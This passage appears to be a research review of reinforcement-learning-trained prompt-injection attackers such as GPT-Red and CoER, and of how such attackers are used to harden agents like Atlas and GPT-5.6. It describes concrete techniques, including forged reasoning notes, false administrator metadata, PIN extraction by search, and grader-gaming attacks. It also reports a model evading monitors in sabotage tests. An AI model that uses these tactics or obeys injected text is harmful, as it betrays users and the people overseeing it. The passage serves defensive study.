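Zhang and colleagues measured how much some of this information helps the attacker. They froze a trained CoER attacker and the untrained defender, then withheld parts of the attacker's usual input on 1,187 cases. The attacker could inject up to three times in each task.

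| What the attacker received | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything it normally sees | 38.8 |
| No update on how the agent had reacted | 36.8 |
| The history of a different task | 36.0 |
| No record of the agent's actions and no history | 29.6 |

Removing all the information the attacker got from watching the agent lowered its success rate by about nine percentage points. It still succeeded in nearly 30% of cases, so most of its success didn't depend on that information. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two smaller drops are uncertain. The experiment may also exaggerate the value of the information, because the attacker had always trained with it.

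CoER's attacker never sees private reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure the advantage that OpenAI describes. OpenAI hasn't published a similar experiment for its own attackers.

### Whether privileged access teaches the right lessons

Extra information could also train the defender against the wrong attacks. The attacker earns the same reward for any attack that works, so it will tend to use the easiest one its access allows. If private reasoning reveals that the agent trusts a certain odd phrase, the attacker will use that phrase, and the defender will learn to resist an attack that outsiders might never have found. The attacker then has little reason to develop the slower tactics that outsiders rely on, so the defender gets little practice against them.

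OpenAI reports that its Atlas attacker found strategies that appeared neither in its human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. The attacker may have found them before outsiders did, or outsiders may have been unable to produce some of the attacks, and it is unclear from the report which is true.

GPT-Red imitates the defender's private reasoning, which outsiders don't normally see. This type of attack doesn't seem to require privileged access to that reasoning, since Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. GPT-Red may not have needed the access either, because it started as GPT-5.5 and probably reasons in much the same style as the models it attacks.

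Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on a system it knew less about, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in, but did not fully know the model and software behind the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack relied on false metadata that identified the message's sender as a trusted administrator, a trick an outsider could easily have thought of. So at least some of what GPT-Red learned with privileged access also works without it, although we can't tell how much from a test on one vending machine.

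Developers can reduce the risk by varying the attacker's access. GPT-Red sees the defender's full run only some of the time, so it can't always depend on that access. OpenAI also says it can add tactics seen in real attacks to its training loop, which would cover some of what a privileged attacker misses. A direct test would train one defender against a privileged attacker and another against an attacker with only public information, using the same amount of compute, and then let outsiders attack both. None of the studies in the table includes this test.

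### Tries that build on one another

The frozen attacker that Wallace and colleagues tested did better when it made its attempts in one continuous session than when it made the same number separately. Its weights never changed, so the gain came entirely from reading the earlier results.

One of GPT-Red's attacks shows why this helps so much. The defender held a secret four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red found it by *n-ary search*, which divides the possibilities into $n$ groups, finds out which group contains the answer, and then divides that group again. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so the number of questions needed is

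$$\lceil \log_n 10{,}000 \rceil,$$

which is 14 with two groups and 4 with ten. A separate attempt can't use a partial answer from an earlier one, so it must get the whole PIN at once, and a blind guess is right one time in 10,000. The search works only if the defender lets something slip in each reply. A defender could therefore refuse to state the PIN every time and still give it away.

Most attacks don't divide up so neatly, but the attacker can still use earlier results to decide which approaches to abandon and which to refine. Running a draft several times also shows how reliable it is. In another task, the defender had to report the first European car brand in a message, and GPT-Red tried to make it report the second. GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of its message five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. An attacker that had tested the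 fifth version only once might have seen it work and submitted it.

Attackers can also learn to make better use of their attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in attacking agents, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Letting GPT-5.5 test its drafts raised its success rate considerably. GPT-Red succeeded even more often with the same number of calls to the defender, and it also tended to make more calls.

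An outsider may get only one chance to email a particular victim, but he can first open his own account with the same product and practice by attacking his own inbox. He would see what the agent does, though not its private reasoning, and could keep trying until the provider noticed. So a limit on tries in training mostly reflects limited computing power, and real attackers may not face such a limit.

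More tries help an attacker even against a strong defender. Eight attempts broke CoER's finished defender in about 5% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and each had succeeded at the rate measured in the single-attempt test, that figure would have been only about 2%. The eight attempts came from four saved attackers, and some of these were probably stronger than the one in the single-attempt test or found different weaknesses.

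### Whether a more capable model is a better attacker

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ability, though it concerns harmful requests, not prompt injection. It tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers received instructions for four known jailbreaking methods but no training in attack, and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The study measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

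More capable models were better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the gap in ability is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the typical success rate $s$ follows

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

An attacker that scores 62% should then break a target that scores 38% on about 71% of requests. The predicted rate is about 31% when the two models are equally capable, and about 8% when the 38% model attacks the 62% model.

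Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. The attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in psychology and other social sciences than with those in natural science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be part of the attacker's skill, but they don't claim to have shown a cause.

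It is unclear how far this pattern extends to prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable agents were often easier to hijack, because weaker ones couldn't carry out the attacker's task. The CoER paper has newer results, from one attacker based on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both columns are percentages.

| Target | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
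|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 77.9 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.0 | 0.4 |

Meta-SecAlign-8B completes so few tasks that its low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability. Among the targets that can complete the tasks, the larger models are much harder to attack successfully. But they also had different safety training, and the attacker trained only against the 9B model.

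Training can make up for a large gap in ability. RL-Hammer's small attacker succeeded against GPT-5, and AutoInject's even smaller one succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, although a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, helped AutoInject's attacker by comparing its attempts. Panfilov and colleagues say that their curve may not hold for a weak model trained to attack, because an exam score wouldn't reflect what the model had learned.

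Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 shows the effect of training more clearly, because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and differences between them come from its additional training. Wallace and colleagues set both models to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. The models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones.

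A more capable attacker can also choose better among its own attempts. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and varied the model that judged its attempts. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked hardly changed, but the attempt the judge ranked first worked more often when the judge was more capable. This matters for an attacker like GPT-Red, which must submit a single final attack.

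### Attackers that don't refuse

A capable model that refuses to attack can look incapable, so Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned all 22 of their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. They measured the models' general ability with exam scores from after the fine-tuning, in case it had changed that ability too.

In its smaller experiments, OpenAI also used models that don't refuse, but it started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5. Because a refusal earns no reward, reinforcement learning can probably remove refusals without a separate step, but only if the model sometimes agrees to attack. Wallace and colleagues also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay honest and good at following instructions.

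### Keeping the two sides matched

If the attacker is far weaker or far stronger than the defender, one side has little to learn from. Zhang and colleagues may have run into this problem when they froze their finished defender and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.59% of the runs in which its text reached the agent. The defender may be very robust, but the attacker may also have had too few successes to learn from, as Shilov and colleagues suspected of the attacker they trained against their attention gates.

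CoER and AgentSafeEvo keep the attacker and defender roughly equal by starting both from the same model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker from another model family might find weaknesses that one from the same family misses. CoER's defender did much worse against GPT-5.4's attacks on AgentLAB, but GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and the tasks were different, so the difference in model family may not be the reason.

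OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of older and newer models, up to GPT-5.5. The weaker models can provide early rewards, as the easy target does in RL-Hammer. When the attacker falls behind, the developer can also help it earn rewards by giving it more tries or better information, then remove that help once the attacker starts to win too often.

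## Developers' reports on hardening their products

OpenAI has described two programmes that use a trained attacker, one for the agent in its Atlas browser and another, called GPT-Red, for its main models. Nearly all the results come from OpenAI's own tests. A company that hardens a product decides which results to publish, and it usually changes many other things in the product at the same time.

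### The Atlas update

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025. Security researchers soon manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, as Nolan (2025), a reporter at Fortune, recounts in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. On 22 December, OpenAI announced that it had given all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent's model, with stronger safeguards around it. It made the update after its own attacker found a new class of injections. (The resignation email was one of that attacker's finds.)

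In each cycle, the attacker tests and revises its injections against a simulated run of the agent. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work.

This priority saves compute, because the agent learns little from attacks it always resists. But it risks the kind of cycling seen in the two-tactic game. OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps older attacks in the training mix.

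OpenAI gives three reasons for training the attacker by reinforcement learning:

1. The method suits long attacks, such as a bank transfer, in which reward is rare and comes late.
2. The attacker is itself a frontier model, so it gets better as OpenAI's models do.
3. The method can make use of a great deal of computing, and it resembles what human attackers do, which is to try things and keep what works.

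The first reason holds only if the attacker succeeds often enough to learn, a problem that RL-Hammer and PISmith had to solve. The second reason applies to the defender too. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success depended on the gap in ability between the two sides, and giving both a better base model does not necessarily widen that gap.

OpenAI also uses the attacker's successes to find ways to improve defenses outside the model, namely its monitoring, the safety instructions it puts in the model's context, and the software around the agent. Atlas can already ask the user to confirm before it sends an email or makes a purchase. With the resignation email, a confirmation request would have let the user stop it even though the attack had fooled the agent.

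OpenAI retrained the agent and shipped the result, but it published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so its post doesn't show how much safer the agent became. The company compares prompt injection to scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Some outside experts doubted the whole approach. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that automated red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and that agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whom they should obey. Lower attack success rates would not fully address his concern about how much authority an agent has when an attack succeeds.

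### How OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which it trained from GPT-5.5. The training was on the scale of a production run, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

According to OpenAI's blog post on the work of Wallace and colleagues, the company had GPT-Red write injections for GPT-5.6 once GPT-Red was finished. GPT-5.6, which had not taken part in the self-play, trained on these injections alongside its ordinary tasks.

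The GPT-5.6 results are thus evidence that attacks from a well-trained attacker make good training material, but not about the effects of co-training a product with its attacker. Results from the defenders trained alongside GPT-Red could have provided that evidence, but the paper reports robustness only for the co-trained defenders in its smaller experiments.

OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way, but its two accounts differ on when this began. Wallace and colleagues say that attacks from these versions entered production training as early as GPT-5.2, while according to the blog post, their use began with GPT-5.3.

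The difference affects how to interpret OpenAI's older tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results on two fixed collections of known attacks. The attacks in one arrive through connectors, and those in the other, which is harder, arrive through search results and function calls. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted, as measured by OpenAI.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
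|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

(Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Terra and Luna are cheaper.)

The biggest improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. If the paper's date is right, a trained attacker may have contributed to it. If the blog post's date is right, OpenAI achieved it by other means, perhaps by training on attacks similar to those in the test. Search and function calling improved more gradually, and the largest step came between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, when the attackers were becoming stronger. That timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but the models changed in many other ways over the same period.

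### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's own attacks

According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red very well. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. The ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, since a drop from 60% to 10% and one from 0.6% to 0.1% would both be sixfold.

The largest improvement is against injections that imitate the defender's private reasoning. Wallace and colleagues tested two models on a stored set of these attacks, collected from an attacker that had specialised in them. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI had discovered this weakness through an early version of GPT-Red and then trained against it, so the result shows that the company can fix a weakness it already knows about.

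OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI calculates this rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender, so an attacker that searches for a long time before it succeeds gets a low score. For example, if GPT-Red made 100 attempts at each of 20 scenarios and succeeded once, the rate would be 0.05% (1 in 2,000), even though GPT-Red had broken 5% of the scenarios. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario with this figure, so the true share of broken scenarios could be higher or lower than 5%.

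Indirect injections worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists the rates that OpenAI added to its system card in August: 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the cheapest model, did best on this test but worst on the older search and function-calling test, so these results don't show a consistent effect of size. TechRepublic cautions that the rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in a real product.

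GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, so it was in one respect a weak opponent. When Guo and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against their finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept rising. A new version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 might also do better, but Wallace and colleagues don't report trying this.

OpenAI also doesn't report training a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks. Its main comparison for direct injections is with GPT-5.1, which had a good deal of robustness training but no attacks from a strong trained attacker. GPT-5.6 is also several releases newer and more capable, and OpenAI changed much else between the two. The smaller experiments on IH-Challenge tasks hold these differences constant, and a trained attacker gave better results in them, so GPT-Red probably accounts for some of GPT-5.6's improvement, though how much is unknown.

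A model's resistance also varies with the test. Wallace and colleagues report resistance between just over 50% and 89% on attacks and types of task that OpenAI withheld from training. These figures are well below those for GPT-Red's ordinary attempts.

Learning to resist injections seems to have done little to help GPT-5.6 Sol resist jailbreaks. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and the attacks it wrote for GPT-5.6 were injections. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still revising the test.

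The GPT-Red figures apply to only some of the models that OpenAI calls GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ran their tests at roughly a high reasoning setting, which gives the model more time to notice an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the versions released in August for everyday use in ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for safety at the lowest reasoning setting. The only injection result it reports is a perfect score on the connector test, which GPT-5.5 had already passed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work continued to use the July versions, and a successful injection could do more damage there.

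### Whether GPT-5.6 became less useful

In the blog post, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer simply by doing less, and says it checked both general capabilities and needless refusals. It reports that all normal capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions, rather than simply starting to refuse legitimate requests.

Little published evidence supports this claim. Wallace and colleagues write that they built tests for needless refusals, but their paper doesn't report the results. Other parts of the system card show that GPT-5.6 is a capable model. For example, Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for doctors, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. But ordinary training also raises such scores, and those gains could hide a small loss caused by the robustness training. Detecting that loss would require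 comparing GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without the attacks.

Small losses are plausible, because GPT-5-Mini became slightly worse at ordinary chat after its IH-Challenge training. OpenAI has not published the two most useful figures for GPT-5.6 as an agent: how often it completes the user's task when an injection is present, and how often it still follows instructions in a document when the user has told it to.

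### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training as a continuation of the GPT-Red approach at larger scale. It gives few details of the method and doesn't specify whether Astra trained in self-play or, like GPT-5.6, on attacks from an attacker that had already been trained.

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. OpenAI made the measurements in the first two rows and the last on its own, and ran the evaluation in the third row with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

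| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attempts that succeeded | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-Red's indirect attempts that succeeded | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Gray Swan's scenarios broken within 15 attempts (estimate) | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52 | 0 |

The failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attempts fell about eighteenfold, but the rate on Gray Swan's attacks fell only about threefold. The two tests count differently. If the 15 attempts in each scenario were independent and equally likely to work, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a three- to fourfold improvement. Real attempts are not independent, so this conversion is rough. Still, the larger gain came on the test whose attacker most resembles the one used in training. (OpenAI's figure for Astra in the Gray Swan test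 is for a version with safeguards enabled, which may have helped it.)

OpenAI separated training from testing more carefully for jailbreaks than for injections. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI describes no such split for the GPT-Red injection tests.

OpenAI built the message-board test to study how agents respond to messages from other agents, and it is separate from the company's injection tests. An agent without internet access has a browsing task, and the browser's local storage contains a simulated message board. Posts on the board encourage the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, so they are in effect indirect injections. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions 52% of the time. Astra interacted with it in 27% of runs and took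 none of the improper actions OpenAI was looking for.

GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts, so its behaviour here suggests that resistance to one style of injection may not extend to another. The attacks GPT-Red practised usually hide a command in the result of a tool the agent was using for its task, whereas the board offers the agent a chance to talk to its peers. However, OpenAI repeatedly revised this test until it produced the behaviour, so the 52% figure is a poor guide to how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. If the company made those revisions while testing Sol, the comparison with Astra is also unfair to Sol, because nobody had tuned the test on Astra.

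### Instructions and monitoring around the model

The Astra report also contains evidence on protections outside the model, like those OpenAI described for Atlas. One such protection is a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The tests cover all unauthorised actions, not just those caused by injections. The figures are OpenAI's own, in per cent.

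| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended result | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leak of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths and only required writing some instructions. It helped Astra much less, and Astra leaked data about as often with the policy as without it. Astra seems to have already learned most of the policy's content in training.

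A confirmation policy written as instructions relies on the model to follow it, so an injection that makes the agent ignore its user might also make it skip the confirmation. TechRepublic recommends having the application's code check each tool call against what the user has authorised, and requiring human approval for payments and data exports. An injection can't make ordinary code skip a check, although an attacker may still be able to deceive the person who gives the approval.

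OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the company now monitors all of the model's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour. But it also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and puts less incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The tests didn't involve injections, so it isn't known whether an outsider's injection could produce the same evasion.

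### Google and Anthropic

Wallace and colleagues also describe two competitors' approaches. They cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, in which the defender earns reward for resisting attacks from human red-teamers, models prompted to attack, or real misuse. Nothing in the description suggests that Anthropic also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. The company may have changed its methods for later models.

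The GPT-Red paper lists Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini against indirect injections among earlier work that either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in few environments, but it doesn't specify which Google did. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both papers, so OpenAI's team knew Google's work at first hand.

Going by these reports, OpenAI is the only one of the three companies that clearly trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to harden its products. Wallace and colleagues have an interest in concluding that other sources of attacks are inadequate, but the RL-Hammer results partly support that conclusion. RL-Hammer's small trained attackers succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in most cases, and also against GPT-5, which OpenAI released before it began using trained attackers in production. All three models are now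 old, so these results can't be used to rank the companies' current defences.

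## The attacks that trained attackers find, compared with human ones

A defender trained against GPT-Red practises on the tactics GPT-Red finds. This should help against people who use the same tactics, but may not against people who use different ones. Wallace and colleagues print enough examples to compare their attackers' tactics with those that several hundred people tried in a public competition in late 2025.

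### False authority, finished tasks and workflow data

The crudest tactic is the plain override, a command to forget earlier instructions and do something else. GPT-Red wrote attacks like this in the first steps of its training. They include no reason to comply, and they openly conflict with earlier instructions, which a model trained on the instruction hierarchy has learned to check for.

An attacker can disguise the conflict by claiming false authority. One attacker trained to break GPT-5 wrote a message made to look like the next part of the conversation, with fake high-priority system rules. One of these rules banned the word that the real system message required. The false administrator metadata that fooled OpenAI's vending machine was a more plausible version of the same tactic.

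Another tactic, listed in RETA's strategy dictionary, is to claim that the user's task is over. A forged assistant answer followed by a forged user request can have the same effect, because it looks like the start of a new task. In one attack, GPT-Red used a description field in a tool's output to claim that all follow-up tools were disabled and to dictate a sentence for the final answer. The sentence made turning off two-step verification sound like good practice, and GPT-5.4 copied it into its answer.

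Some attacks contain hardly any commands and present the attacker's goal as workflow data. In one example, a coding agent ran a project's checks and got an error message that the check script lacked a required step. That step would have downloaded and run the attacker's program. GPT-5.5 added the step and ran the checks again, while GPT-5.6 ran the checking program directly and left the script unchanged. This tactic is hard to train against because a coding agent is supposed to respond to error messages and has to judge whether the suggested repair makes sense.

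GPT-Red can also use an image generator to put instructions into pictures. It made a receipt in the style of the coffee shop in its scenario and included a web address where stolen data would be sent. Such a picture looks like a genuine document and could pass a filter that reads only text. But Wallace and colleagues give no success rates for images. *Render Before Reading* found that injections worked far less often after a defence turned them into pictures, so putting an instruction in an image is not an advantage in itself.

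### Text that imitates the defender's own reasoning

A reasoning model writes private notes, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts. It has to rely on the conclusions in these notes, or it would need to repeat every step. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that looks like the model's notes and describes the harmful action as already checked and approved.

The attack in GPT-Red's main example is a search result containing realistic content, notes citing an invented policy, reasoning about how the policy applies, and a command that sends out user data. The defender refers to the notes as if it had written them and runs the command. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Choquette-Choo compares the attack to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it.

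Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why this works. They gave a language model a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning, and had it write notes that justified complying. They added the notes to the request and sent the result to the target once, without revising it. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with plain requests and standard jailbreaks at most 4% of the time. With the forged notes, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all versions of GPT-5, complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

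The forged notes also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time, except on the smallest open model, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged notes raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The notes' success depended heavily on their style and hardly at all on the quality of their argument. Notes with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for notes with a plausible one. When Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite the notes to keep the argument but remove the target's typical phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

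To see how a model represents the source of a text, they built *role probes*, as follows:

1. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool.
2. They ran the model on each version and recorded its hidden state $h_t$, the list of numbers that the network computes at token $t$.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell from $h_t$ which tags surrounded the text. The passages were identical, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.
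4. They applied the classifier to new text. For private reasoning, its output is

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t).$$

The researchers first tried this on a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The classifier had learned only from tags, but it responded to the style of the text even when the tags contradicted it. The same thing happened in 200 real conversations with four open models. Text written by users still registered as user text 76% to 88% of the time after the researchers labelled it as tool output.

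The probes also predicted which attacks would work before the model had written anything. Forged notes averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attacks by this score, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. They then put the same command into web pages with 212 different framings and measured how strongly it registered as the user's. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. Stating that the text came from the user was among the most effective ways to raise the score. Forged reasoning and false claims of authority may therefore exploit the same weakness.

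Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by memorising known attacks, not by recognising where text comes from. Their evidence is good but limited. They could examine only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they don't know what happens inside GPT-5. Rewriting the notes may also have changed something else that matters, such as how confident the notes sound.

GPT-5.6 now resists about 96% of OpenAI's stored attacks of this kind. It may have learned to tell its own reasoning from text written by someone else, which would help against new imitations, or it may have learned to disregard anything that looks like stray notes. Ye and colleagues argue that a model of the second sort would have to disregard its own reasoning too, because it can't tell the two apart. OpenAI could investigate this by running role probes on a model before and after training on GPT-Red's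 attacks, but Wallace and colleagues report no such test.

In OpenAI's co-training runs, imitated reasoning appeared later than simple overrides. One likely reason is that an override needs only a sentence, while a convincing imitation needs several parts that fit together, so an untrained attacker rarely produces one by chance. Training also puts little pressure on the attacker to find better attacks while overrides still work.

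Wallace and colleagues say that their attacker, GPT-Red, found the tactic independently of Ye and colleagues, but people were already using it in the competition in late 2025. OpenAI's accounts don't include the date of GPT-Red's discovery, so we can't tell who was first. GPT-Red may well have found the tactic without help, but this isn't clear evidence that it can find attacks that people can't.

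### Real failures and attacks on the grader

Some attacks earned reward in training without exposing a flaw in the defender. One is the request for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code counts as breaking a ban on symbols.

Other harmless-looking requests do cause real failures. In one task, the defender had to keep a PIN secret. The attacker pretended to help and asked for a search pattern that would detect whether the PIN had leaked. Any pattern that matches the PIN contains it, so a defender that writes one reveals the PIN. In another task, the attacker spelled a banned word in character codes inside a small program and got the defender to work out what the program would print. The defender can't see that the request conflicts with the rule until it has decoded the word.

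The car-brand task falls in between. The system message told the defender to report the first European brand in "the attacker's message". GPT-Red put one brand in a block labelled as a database record and another in a block labelled as the attacker's message, and the defender reported the brand in the second block. The grader counted this as a failure because both blocks were part of the message. But the rule was ambiguous, and the defender followed a possible reading of it rather than being persuaded to disobey.

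A developer could separate these cases by asking whether whoever wrote the rule would object to the reply. Only a person or another model can judge that, which brings back the errors that IH-Challenge's simple grading programs were meant to avoid. Without this check, training on edge cases could teach a model odd habits, such as refusing to write Chinese whenever a rule bans symbols.

These cases also affect how OpenAI measures progress. One of its tests of GPT-5.6 against direct injections uses only edge-case attacks, from an attacker that specialised in exploiting ambiguous tasks and reward code, so a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned what the grader accepts.

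### The tactics people used in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The agents in the scenarios called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots.

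Participants saw the conversation so far, where their text would go and the exact action they had to cause. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise before submitting. Random aliases hid the models' names. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the conditions in only about half of those.

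Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, but people still succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to classify the attacks by 27 strategies. Each attempt used four on average. Imitated reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by telling the agent to stop thinking critically, at 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment, at 4.0%. These differences are small, and participants who reused a favourite strategy many times could have affected them. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so Dziemian and colleagues were unsure whether imitated reasoning would work on models that reason. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that it does.

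Some of the human attacks were very repetitive. In the most widely successful template, the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. One participant wrote all 63 of the template's successful attacks, which were nearly identical and spanned 21 scenarios and nine models. People reuse whatever works, as trained attackers do, but a competition with hundreds of entrants still collects many different attacks.

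Attacks that worked on strong models were more general. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This supports OpenAI's decision to include its most robust models among GPT-Red's opponents, since an attacker that trains only on weak models might never need more general tactics.

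### GPT-Red's 84% against 13% for people

OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on a copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports in its blog post on GPT-Red that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the competition's own results. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any model, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of its scenarios. The 13% can't be the share of attempts that succeeded either, because that was at most 8.5% for any model.

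The GPT-Red paper describes the same comparison as one between average attack success rates. The 13% may therefore be how often a set of human attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1, though this is a guess because neither account explains the calculation. If people had written many of those attacks for other models, the comparison would be unfair to them, because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's copy may also have included only some of the scenarios. If it covered the same scenarios, GPT-Red would still have a clear lead, but it would have broken at most 2.4 times as many as people did, instead of more than six times as many.

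The conditions differed in other ways too:

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red in OpenAI's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before the final attack | Yes | Yes, with tools for running many variations |
| Effort | Roughly 600 attempts per model and scenario on average, but fewer on GPT-5.1 | Number of queries behind the 84% not given |
| Had to hide the attack from the user | In most scenarios | Not stated |
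| GPT-5.1's reasoning | Switched off | Not stated for this test |

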